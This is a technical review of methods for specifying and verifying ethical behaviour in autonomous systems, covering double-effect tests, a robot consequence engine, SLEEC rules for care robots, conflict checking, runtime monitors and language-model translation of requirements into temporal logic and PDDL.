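Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave, and the intended consequence of switching on the lights is that the lights are on. The designers expected the house to do both, but it did not.

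Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4. Having the lights on has negative utility, but it lets people see, which lets them leave, which makes them safe, so a bad consequence is a means to a good one. Dennis and Fisher have not settled on a solution, but are inclined to treat electricity use as a further consequence of having the lights on. The lights would then have no negative utility, and the electricity use would not cause anything else.

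However, at least one other condition fails besides condition 4. The table below treats switching on the lights and evacuating as a single option. It assumes that the fire makes the house dangerous and that anything without a listed utility has a utility of zero.

| Condition | Original model | Electricity use as a separate consequence | Safety also listed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions not negative | Met | Met | Met |
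| 2. No negative intended consequence | Fails: lights on is −1 | Met | Met |
| 3. A positive intended consequence | Fails: leaving is 0, lights on is −1 | Fails: both are 0 | Met: safety is 10 |
| 4. No negative means to a positive end | Fails: lights on leads to safety | Met | Met |
| 5. Positive total | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 | Met: 9 | Met: 9 |

The proposed repair fixes conditions 2 and 4, but the house still does not evacuate because no intended consequence has positive utility. The model does not list safety as an intended consequence of evacuating. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention would have counted it as one, because if people were going to be safe anyway, the house would do better to leave the lights off and do nothing.

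The other three options in the original model fail too. If the house evacuates without the lights, nobody can see to leave, and the total utility is zero. Switching on the lights alone gives −1. Doing nothing gives zero and has no good intended consequence. Unlike a ranking, which always has at least one best option, a test can reject every option. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues specify that Juno does nothing when it finds no permissible action, which is dangerous in a fire.

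A deeper problem is that the doctrine concerns serious harms such as death, but the model measures them on the same scale as an electricity bill. Any cost that contributes to a good result therefore makes an action impermissible. A version of the example in Dennis's 2023 slides gives leaving the house a utility of −1. Under the five conditions, evacuation would then be impermissible even in daylight, because leaving is the means to safety. The Juno paper avoids this by setting the cost of leaving to zero when there is a fire.

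Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check a related smart home against G(Bel *fire* → F *evacuate*), where *evacuate* means that the house attempts an evacuation. They proved that the property held when the house used either of two other ethical tests, but they do not report a result for double effect. The first test was utilitarian and chose the action with the greatest total utility. The second was based on Kant's principle that nobody should be used merely as a means, and the utilitarian test then chose among the actions it allowed.

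The two tests differ on less urgent matters. If noisy children are disturbing a parent who wants to watch television, the utilitarian house switches on their games console. The Kantian house does not, because that would use the children only to benefit the parent. It does switch on the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because the children benefit from that too.

### Robots that simulate the consequences

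The aircraft and the smart home both had to be given the outcome of each action. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that predicts outcomes itself, using a "consequence engine" that simulates the robot's possible actions before it chooses one. The simulation includes nearby people or robots, so the engine can also predict what will happen to them if the robot does nothing.

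In their main example, a robot and a person are both near a hole. The engine scores each outcome from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
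| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here, it moves ahead and right, because a gentle collision is better than a fall.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole, using other robots as stand-ins for people. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each. The robot always avoided the hole when it was alone, and always rescued a single "person" by getting in their way. The researchers then added a second person, equally far from the hole, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

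A blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. The robot rescued one person in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. In many of the failures, the robot had enough time to save one person, but it started towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time.

The robot's problem was a lack of commitment, in Bratman's sense. It made a new decision every half second, and nothing in its design favoured finishing a rescue it had begun. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* describes a solution, which is to break ties at random and then stick to the choice. A trace can be disastrous even if each decision in it is reasonable by itself, so an ethical specification should cover sequences of actions as well as single choices.

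### What model checking showed about the engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the consequence engine in a form that AJPF could check. The original robot added up weighted scores for danger and for distance to its goal. The new engine instead selects the actions least harmful to humans, and then, from those, the actions least harmful to the robot. This is another strict ranking, but of humans and robots instead of principles. It cannot express an exception such as letting the robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.

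They first put the engine in a simple world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people who might move towards it at each step. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not verify that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person in danger. A more limited property did hold for each person:

G((Bel *danger* ∧ Bel *path*) → G ¬Bel *fallen*)

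If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that they have fallen. This property was not tested on the dilemma of two people in danger, which never arose in the grid because the hole blocked the robot's path to the second person whenever both moved towards it together. The PRISM model checker calculated that the first person never falls and that the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. Dennis and colleagues warn that these figures differ greatly from the real robots' results, mainly because the grid is crude.

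They then checked the engine without specifying a particular world. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. That gives 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 in total. AJPF verified that the engine selects an action that leads to the human falling into the hole only if all the other actions do too.

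This is much stronger evidence about the engine's choices than the grid, since it covers every combination of predictions. But it assumes that the predictions are correct and covers only one decision at a time. A robot with this engine could still turn back and forth between two people, because the order of priority does not break ties between equally good actions. The engine also cannot detect when an acceptable action now will leave only bad options later.

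### When people disagree about the right answer

One objection to verifying ethical behaviour is that people disagree about what is ethical, so it is unclear what a verifier should check. Dennis and Fisher point out that people do not generally agree on many trolley problems, and that small changes in how the problems are described alter their answers.

One response is to ask the people affected to approve the values and priorities in advance, so that the system is correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher reject this because many people would have approved the smart home's rules, which looked sensible one by one, without noticing that together they prevented an evacuation.

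They propose checking two other kinds of property. The first kind concerns the implementation, such as whether the agent always chooses the least bad option according to its policy. For example, they verified that a robot using Asimov's laws as a test policy chooses a task that violates the third law (self-protection) only when every alternative violates the first (protecting humans) or second (obedience). The second kind concerns specific scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as evacuating a burning house.

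People who disagree about trolley problems can still agree that a pilot should prefer an empty field to a crowded one, and a policy that fails such a test is clearly wrong. However, scenarios test only the parts of a policy that they use. In the landing example, no option violates the principles about animals or the aircraft itself. If someone accidentally swapped those two principles in the ranking, the aircraft would make the same choices in every combination of landing sites, and the check would still pass. Engineers therefore need scenarios in which each pair of neighbouring principles conflicts, and people will disagree about the right choice in some of them.

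Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat the scenario checks whenever those values change. It could then warn its users if their preferences conflict with widely accepted standards.

### Deontic temporal logic and Formal Raising

Recent work combines duties with time, so that a specification can require an agent to do something later or to keep doing it. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes two examples. Priya and Rao (2025) add temporal operators to obligation, permission and prohibition, and use automated theorem proving to check properties such as fairness. They apply the method to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith (2026) model each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse an unmanned aircraft as its circumstances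 change.

Drechsler and Plump propose Formal Raising, which would use ethical properties throughout an AI system's development. A reasoning program would compare possible actions, and developers would turn the results into training examples and feedback. So far Drechsler and Plump have written the comparison program and worked through some examples, but have not trained a model this way.

The program gives each property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. It compares two actions at the highest priority where their numbers of violations differ, much as the aircraft compares plans. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth would endanger a life, so the program ranks the lie higher, though it still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority, the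 program reports that it cannot rank them, and a person can then choose one or add another property. Winfield's robot had no way to signal a tie.

Some properties can also be "hard". The program rejects any action that violates a hard property if there is an alternative that does not, whatever the other priorities. In Drechsler and Plump's table, which they present only as an illustration, non-discrimination is hard but protecting life is not. Because of this one setting, their program would let someone die rather than save them by using a discriminatory criterion.

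Drechsler and Plump also extend the method to traces. For instance, a property might require an agent to help within two steps of detecting a threat to someone's life. If helping means disclosing private information, the emergency property has the higher priority and the agent should disclose it.

They see it as an advantage that nobody has to write exceptions such as "lying is allowed when it protects life", because these follow from the priorities. The drawback is that the same ranking has to suit every situation. If the agent can protect someone's medical records only by telling a trivial lie, the program discloses the records, because truthfulness ranks above privacy. Ranking privacy above truthfulness would fix this case but would also justify serious lies to protect trivial secrets. To treat both cases sensibly, the developers would have to define the properties more finely or write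 the exceptions after all.

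## Social, legal and ethical rules with exceptions

Drechsler and Plump hoped that priorities would save developers from writing exceptions. With SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, developers instead write the exceptions explicitly. Each rule is normative, meaning that it specifies what an agent must or must not do when some event occurs. A defeater is a stated exception that cancels or replaces what the rule requires. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define a formal language for these rules, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists.

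### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the example of a prototype care robot. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help if there is a fire or the person falls. The engineers first list what the robot can sense and do. A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users then works in three steps:

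1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot, such as human autonomy.
2. They find a proxy for each principle, meaning something concrete that the robot can detect or do. Assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect it through speech recognition.
3. They ask how each capability should be used in light of these proxies, and write the answers as rules.

If a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, the engineers add it or the group thinks again. Calinescu and colleagues count cancelling the robot as a valid result. The finished rules have this form:

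when *event* and *condition*, then *response* within *time*, unless *exception*, then *other response*

The condition, the time limit and everything from "unless" onwards are optional. Conditions and exceptions refer to measures, which are values that the robot can look up, such as whether the user is busy. The care robot has three rules:

- R1: when it is mealtime, then inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, then remind them later.
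- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when a person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, then do not call emergency support within 4 minutes.

In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, every prohibition needs a time limit, so that it does not disable an action forever. An "otherwise" clause can specify what the agent must do if it misses a deadline. For example, a firefighting drone that films near a person must sound an alarm within 2 seconds; otherwise, it must fly home.

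### Reading nested exceptions

A rule can have several exceptions, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Another of the drone's rules requires it to sound an alarm when its camera starts. The first exception is that if a person is nearby, the drone must go home instead. The second applies when the temperature is above 35°C and gives no alternative response, so it cancels the requirement. Getir Yaman and colleagues test the last exception first and apply it whenever its condition is true. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into classical logic and treat each exception as an exception to the one before, so it applies only if all the earlier ones hold.

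| Person nearby | Above 35°C | Last exception wins | Each exception needs the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The two readings often agree, so the difference is easy to miss. Troquard and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Both readings give the same answer in all four cases because the last exception restores the original response.

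The choice matters more in a rule for a robot that supervises exercise, from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The rule has three exceptions, in this order: if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them; if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do; and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard's reading, so a patient who finishes every repetition but is in pain gets the next exercise. A tool that gave priority to the last exception would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems.

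This logic also requires each condition in a rule to be either true or false, although a person can be more or less distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) therefore represents SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true.

### A fall followed by a fire

The care robot's rules R2 and R3 each look sensible, but they can contradict each other. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. R3 then forbids calling from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *t*, R2 requires a call between *t* and *t* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if that whole period lies within the ban (*t* + 2 ≤ 4), which happens when the alarm sounds no more than 2 minutes after the fall.

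| Alarm sounds at | R2 requires a call between | Time left under a 4-minute ban | Time left under a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | 0 and 2 | None | After 1, up to 2 |
| Minute 1 | 1 and 3 | None | After 1, up to 3 |
| Minute 2 | 2 and 4 | None | 2 to 4 |
| Minute 3 | 3 and 5 | After 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |

Calinescu and colleagues write that the conflict arises when there is an alarm within three minutes of the fall, but this does not match the figures in their rules. After an alarm at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end and call before minute 5.

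They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Because the alarm sounds at minute 0 or later, the deadline for calling is never earlier than minute 2, which leaves at least a minute to call after the ban ends. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also work.

If the alarm sounds before the fall, the robot can avoid the problem by calling straight away. But if the robot has not yet called when the user falls, a four-minute ban blocks the call until after the deadline. A one-minute ban also blocks it for too long if the alarm sounded at least a minute before the fall, so the repaired rules are safe only for a robot that responds to alarms in less than a minute.

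R3 has a second fault. A person who is unconscious cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help in the first four minutes, when the person may need it most. The repair adds a measure of whether the user is responsive, and applies the ban only to someone who is responsive and does not assent:

| User after a fall | Original R3 | Repaired R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
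| Responsive, does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The robot now needs a way to detect unresponsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. In the rule language, a measure's value is available immediately, but a real robot has to wait for an answer. Its engineers must decide how long it waits before treating the person as unresponsive, and that wait uses up part of the four minutes.

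### Two ways to check a rule set

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a process algebra. A process algebra describes a system as processes that take part in events together, and in tock-CSP the event "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule's process waits for its trigger, allows only behaviour that satisfies the response, and then starts waiting again. If the smoke alarm sounds immediately after the fall, R2's process does not allow a third tock before a call, and R3's process does not allow a call before the fourth tock, so neither can continue.

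The FDR model checker uses this translation to find two kinds of fault in pairs of rules. Two rules **conflict** if no agent can always obey both, and one is **redundant** if any agent that obeys the other also obeys it. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, an editor that automates these steps. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to help people understand and fix the faults.

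Checking rules in pairs misses faults that arise only from three or more rules together. Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, a second requires it to signal immediately after the request, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does alone. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant.

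Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, therefore check all the rules at once. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, turns the rules into one logical formula and searches for a trace that satisfies it along with some extra condition:

| Fault | The tool looks for a trace that | There is a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | obeys all the rules and triggers a given rule | no such trace exists |
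| Redundancy | obeys all the other rules and breaks a given rule | no such trace exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | obeys all the rules and includes a desired behaviour | no such trace exists |
| Insufficiency | obeys all the rules and includes an unwanted behaviour | such a trace exists |

R3 is over-restrictive because it forbids helping an unconscious person. In another example, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It will be gone within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay with the user for half an hour.

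The robot can usually obey R2, so the conflict between R2 and R3 is situational and does not fit the first row of the table. To find such conflicts, LEGOS-SLEEC searches for a moment when a rule applies but other rules forbid its response for all the remaining time. The smoke alarm example compares time periods in the same way. This search misses some conflicts that depend on obligations arising later, so situational conflicts may exist even when it finds none.

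Errors in the tool can also affect its results. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) encoded SLEEC checks for a different solver, and the two sets of answers sometimes disagreed. The disagreements revealed a few bugs in the original encoding.

### Faults in nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a drone that detects tree disease, a hospital triage system and a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. The rules' authors were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, who had already reviewed them by hand. The tool took less than a minute per project. According to the paper's table of results, it found these genuine faults:

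| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

That makes 68, although the abstract gives a total of 62. There were also six false alarms, all supposed insufficiencies. The manual review had probably removed the obvious conflicts, but it left 20 that arise only in particular circumstances, eight of them in the driver-monitoring system. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar case that LEGOS-SLEEC found in another project. A patient switches to a more private setting while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new setting forbids the tracking, but another rule requires it to continue.

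The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper and judged for themselves which faults were genuine. Feng and colleagues kept the rule writers separate from the tool's developers, but did not include a control group working without the tool. The study is therefore good evidence that careful writers leave faults in their rules, but weaker evidence of how much the tool would help an outside team.

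### Checking a robot's design

A robot can still break rules that are consistent with each other. Engineers can check for this before building the robot by drawing its control software in RoboChart, a diagram language based on state machines. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the language already used to express the rules, and a model checker looks for a trace of the design that breaks a rule.

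Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose designers mistakenly let it finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker found that this design violates R3, and printed a counterexample in which each tock is one minute:

| Minutes since the fall | Events |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | It is mealtime and the user is not busy. The robot informs the user, and a minute later starts fetching ingredients. |
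| 0 | The user falls. |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients. |
| 5 | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support. |

The user agreed to the call, so R3 required the robot to make it within four minutes, but the robot called after five. If it had abandoned the ingredients immediately and everything else had taken the same time, it would have called after two minutes. Repairing R3 does not fix this, because the repaired rule has the same deadline when the user agrees.

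Once a design passes, existing tools can generate code from the diagram. The check covers the robot's decisions and their timing in the model, and assumes that the robot detects the fall.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Engineers can also build the rules into a runtime monitor that intervenes in the robot's behaviour, but they have to translate the rules accurately. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for the repaired R3 that blocks the call unless the user assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. If built as described, the guardrail would bring back the second fault, because an unconscious user cannot assent.

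De Sanctis and colleagues automate the translation with SLEEC@run.time, which compiles the rules into a formal model that runs alongside the robot. One component turns sensor data into the conditions used in the rules, a second runs the model to determine what the robot must do, and a third converts the result into tasks that override the robot's existing plans. Engineers can replace the rules without changing the rest of the software.

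They tested it with nine rules for a robot that guides diabetes patients through meals and exercise. In 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, the system always chose the response the rules required. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and no more than 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. They then generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one clause. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. For rule sets about as large as the one for self-driving cars in Feng and colleagues' study, it averaged 15 milliseconds.

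These results show that the system applies the rules correctly and quickly when it knows the facts. The tests used simulated sensor readings, so they did not measure how often a robot would misjudge whether a patient is asleep or in pain. The timing also stopped when the robot received its instructions, before it changed tasks. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a robot must reach a stable state before it can safely change tasks, and in the RoboChart example the slow change of task broke the rule. They also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that version does not yet support time limits.

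### Situations that no rule covers

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's objection that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. Feng and colleagues' results support him. Insufficiency was the most common fault and appeared in all nine projects, and the most common repair was to add a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC finds a gap only if someone has already described the unwanted behaviour. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) explains that such lists are hard to complete because what is obviously reasonable to people is difficult to write down as requirements, and because a robot in the real world affects many people besides its users, including bystanders.

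Experts can help find gaps in a set of rules, but they may disagree about what a rule is for. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had published work on SLEEC rules. One suggested adding a rule for a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising. The researchers disagreed about whether a rule on sharing patients' data protects autonomy or only meets a legal requirement.

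The best defence of SLEEC rules is that they do not have to cover every circumstance. They apply to one robot with a known list of capabilities, and people can add to them after an incident. A rule about smoke alarms is useful even if nobody has thought about floods. This is a good reason to use incomplete rules, but it does not justify treating whatever they leave out as acceptable. De Sanctis and colleagues' formal definition does so by classing a situation as ethically acceptable if no rule is triggered. They state that this assumes a complete set of rules, and admit that theirs may be incomplete. An ethical policy that ranks principles can at least compare options in an unforeseen situation, provided that something can work out which principles each option violates.

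The repaired R3 has a gap of this kind, since it does not specify whether the robot may call for help after the first minute if a conscious person still refuses it. The original rule left this open only after four minutes, so shortening the ban to resolve the conflict with R2 also shortened the time for which the user's refusal counts. The group could instead keep the four-minute ban and add an exception for fires.

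## Whether a formula says what its author meant

Even a flawless check can return "no violation found" if the formula is wrong, and engineers may then deploy an agent they would otherwise have kept testing. Rules can look right to their authors and still be wrong, as happened with the smart home.

Researchers make such mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody noticed. They tested students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, and both groups made similar errors. They had the most trouble translating English into LTL, which is what people have to do when they write a specification.

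### Two errors on one trace

Suppose the delivery robot has two more requirements. It must stop at the next step if there is a person in its way, and it must stop within two steps if someone presses its red button. An engineer writes:

- G(*person* → X *stopped*)
- G(*button* → F *stopped*)

The proposition *person* is true when the camera reports a person. Unfortunately, nobody has connected the camera in the simulator, which produces this trace:

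| Step | What happens | *person* | *button* | *stopped* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot drives down the hall | false | false | false |
| 1 | Someone presses the button | false | true | false |
| 2 | The robot keeps driving | false | false | false |
| 3 | A visitor steps in front of it | false | false | false |
| 4 | The robot hits the visitor | false | false | false |
| 5 | The robot stops | false | false | true |
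| 6 and ever after | The robot drives on | false | false | false |

Both formulas are true on this trace. An "if … then" statement is false only when its condition is true and its result is false. Since *person* is never true, the first formula holds vacuously, that is, whatever the robot does. The second formula holds because the robot eventually stops, four steps after someone pressed the button.

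The first formula translates the requirement well, and the fault is in the simulator. In the second, the engineer wrote "eventually" where the requirement had a deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses the deadline as a time limit on the "eventually" operator: G(*button* → F[0,2] *stopped*). This version is false on the trace, because the robot is still moving at step 3.

### Vacuity checks, example traces and mutation

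A vacuity check replaces part of a formula with something harder to satisfy and tests the new formula. If the new formula also holds, the replaced part made no difference to the original result. Replacing X *stopped* with "false" turns the first formula into G(*person* → false), which is true only if no person ever appears. The trace satisfies this formula too, so the original result is not evidence about stopping.

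Hardware engineers reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new design, and that these vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. Commercial model checkers now routinely check for them, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For example, a rule about a second camera passes vacuously but harmlessly on a robot with only one camera.

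Some formulas contain a part that is redundant whatever the system does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example F[0,10](*speed* > 100 ∨ F[0,10](*speed* > 80)). Any vehicle that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80 at that moment, so the condition *speed* > 100 adds nothing. The author probably meant something else, and software can detect the redundancy before anyone has built the vehicle.

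A vacuity check does not find the missing deadline. Replacing F *stopped* with "false" gives G ¬*button*, which is false at step 1. Replacing *button* with "true" gives G F *stopped*, which is false because the robot never stops again after step 5. Both replacements make the formula false, so the check reports no vacuity.

Example traces are better suited to catching this error. A tool can take the engineer's formula and a close variant, such as the one with a two-step limit, and search for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. The engineer can then decide, without knowing any LTL, whether a robot may stop four steps after someone presses the button. But this works only if someone or something proposes the right variant, and it would not have exposed the disconnected camera, because every example for the first formula would look right.

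**Mutation** means deliberately breaking the system to see whether the check detects the fault. If the engineer deletes the code that brakes for people and the first formula still passes, something is wrong with the check. If the engineer delays the response to the button by 100 steps and the second formula still passes, the formula is missing its deadline. Deleting the response to the button would not reveal the missing deadline, because the second formula would fail either way, and the engineer would then trust it too much.

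Mutation is also useful where no automatic vacuity check exists. *Bounded Loops* notes that software around LLM agents often accepts a task as finished when a command or set of tests succeeds. If none of the tests runs the new code, they succeed for much the same reason as the rule about people.

### Translation by language models

Since few people can write temporal logic, researchers increasingly use language models to write it. The prompt usually contains the requirement, the permitted operators and a few worked examples, and the model returns a formula with an explanation of its propositions. For STL, it also has to supply numbers and time limits. Planning languages need a different kind of translation. In PDDL, the most common planning language, a domain file defines the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The language model usually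 writes the problem file, and a conventional planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Software can easily detect invalid syntax in a formula, but errors of meaning are harder to spot. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models a requirement that permits manual override except under two special conditions. A typical answer, simplified here, was G(¬*special* → X *override*), where *override* means that manual override is permitted. When a special condition applies, the left side is false, so the formula is satisfied even if the system permits the override. The formula therefore omits the prohibition, which was the point of the requirement. The models got this requirement right in only 17% of attempts. A vacuity check would probably not catch the error, because ¬*special* is true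 most of the time.

Researchers have tried three main ways to make translations more accurate. The first is to use templates. As Dantas and colleagues describe it, the NL2LTL tool has a language model match each instruction to one of a set of standard patterns. The formula is always well formed, but it can only express what the patterns allow. A common response pattern, G(*a* → F *b*), has no deadline, so a template could produce the same mistake as in the rule about the button.

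The second is **decomposition**, which splits a long requirement into simpler parts. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) does this hierarchically, which Dantas and colleagues say reduces errors of meaning but does not eliminate them. The tool NL2Spec shows the user which fragment of the sentence became which piece of the formula. An author who sees "stops within two steps" next to F *stopped* can correct that piece without changing the rest.

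The third is to ask **clarifying questions**. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, trained one detector for missing information and another for sentences with several possible meanings. In their example, a user writes that during seconds 10 to 150, if signal *x₁* exceeds 0.2, then signal *x₂* will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much *x₂* should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when *x₁* first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

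F[10,150](*x₁* > 0.2) → G[0,30](*x₂* < 0.5)

The questions were good, but this formula is still wrong in two ways. The paper defines the operators so that G[0,30] covers the first 30 seconds of the run. If *x₁* first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula restricts *x₂* during a period that ended 70 seconds earlier. The formula also requires *x₂* to be below 0.5, but the user wanted it to fall by 0.5. Clarifying a sentence therefore does not guarantee that the model will translate it correctly.

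On two sets of requirements, ClarifySTL's formulas matched the reference in 67% and 71% of cases, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system. The people answering its questions were researchers and graduate students with at least three years' experience of STL, so ordinary users might benefit less. Asking questions was also not enough by itself. When Fang and colleagues prompted five general-purpose models to ask their own questions, all five became more accurate on the first set but slightly less accurate on the second.

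### From Planetarium to the models of 2026

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), the best-known measurement of this problem, tested translation into PDDL. Of the problems written by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model the researchers trained for the task got the meaning right in 34.2%. A planner would have accepted most of the incorrect problems and returned valid plans for tasks other than the ones described.

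Deciding which problems had the right meaning was difficult because many different files can describe the same task. If there are only two blocks, the goal "block 1 is on block 2" already implies that block 2 is on the table, so it makes no difference whether the file states this. Planetarium's algorithm handles such cases in three steps:

1. It turns the starting facts and the goal of each file into graphs that link objects to the facts about them.
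2. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. It looks for a way to pair up the objects in the two files so that the graphs match exactly.

The headline result makes some of the failures look more serious than they were. The models often sorted objects into types, as many published PDDL examples do, although the domain files they were given did not allow this. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored that error.

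Newer models do much better than the 2024 figures that Dantas and colleagues still use as evidence that specification is the bottleneck. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) applied the same equivalence test to about 60 Planetarium problems. Without worked examples, GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right at the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%. Opus reached 100% after automatic feedback and up to two repairs. The problems in this part of the study were small, averaging about 18 facts, while over 97% of Planetarium's problems have more than 20. They were still hard enough that GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model, got only 18.3% right.

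Models also translate informal language well when the domain is narrow. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) found that six models correctly translated more than 92% of video game testers' goals.

Results for temporal logic are more mixed. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study of 15 requirements from real software documents, GPT 5.2 was right in 83% of first attempts. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated random formulas, described them in English and asked models to recover them. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some formulas had nine nested temporal operators, which few engineers would write in a requirement, so the scores probably understate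 how well the models would do on ordinary rules.

The wording of the English descriptions was part of the difficulty. Bayat and colleagues had used language models to rephrase them. After reviewing those that every tested model got wrong, they rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

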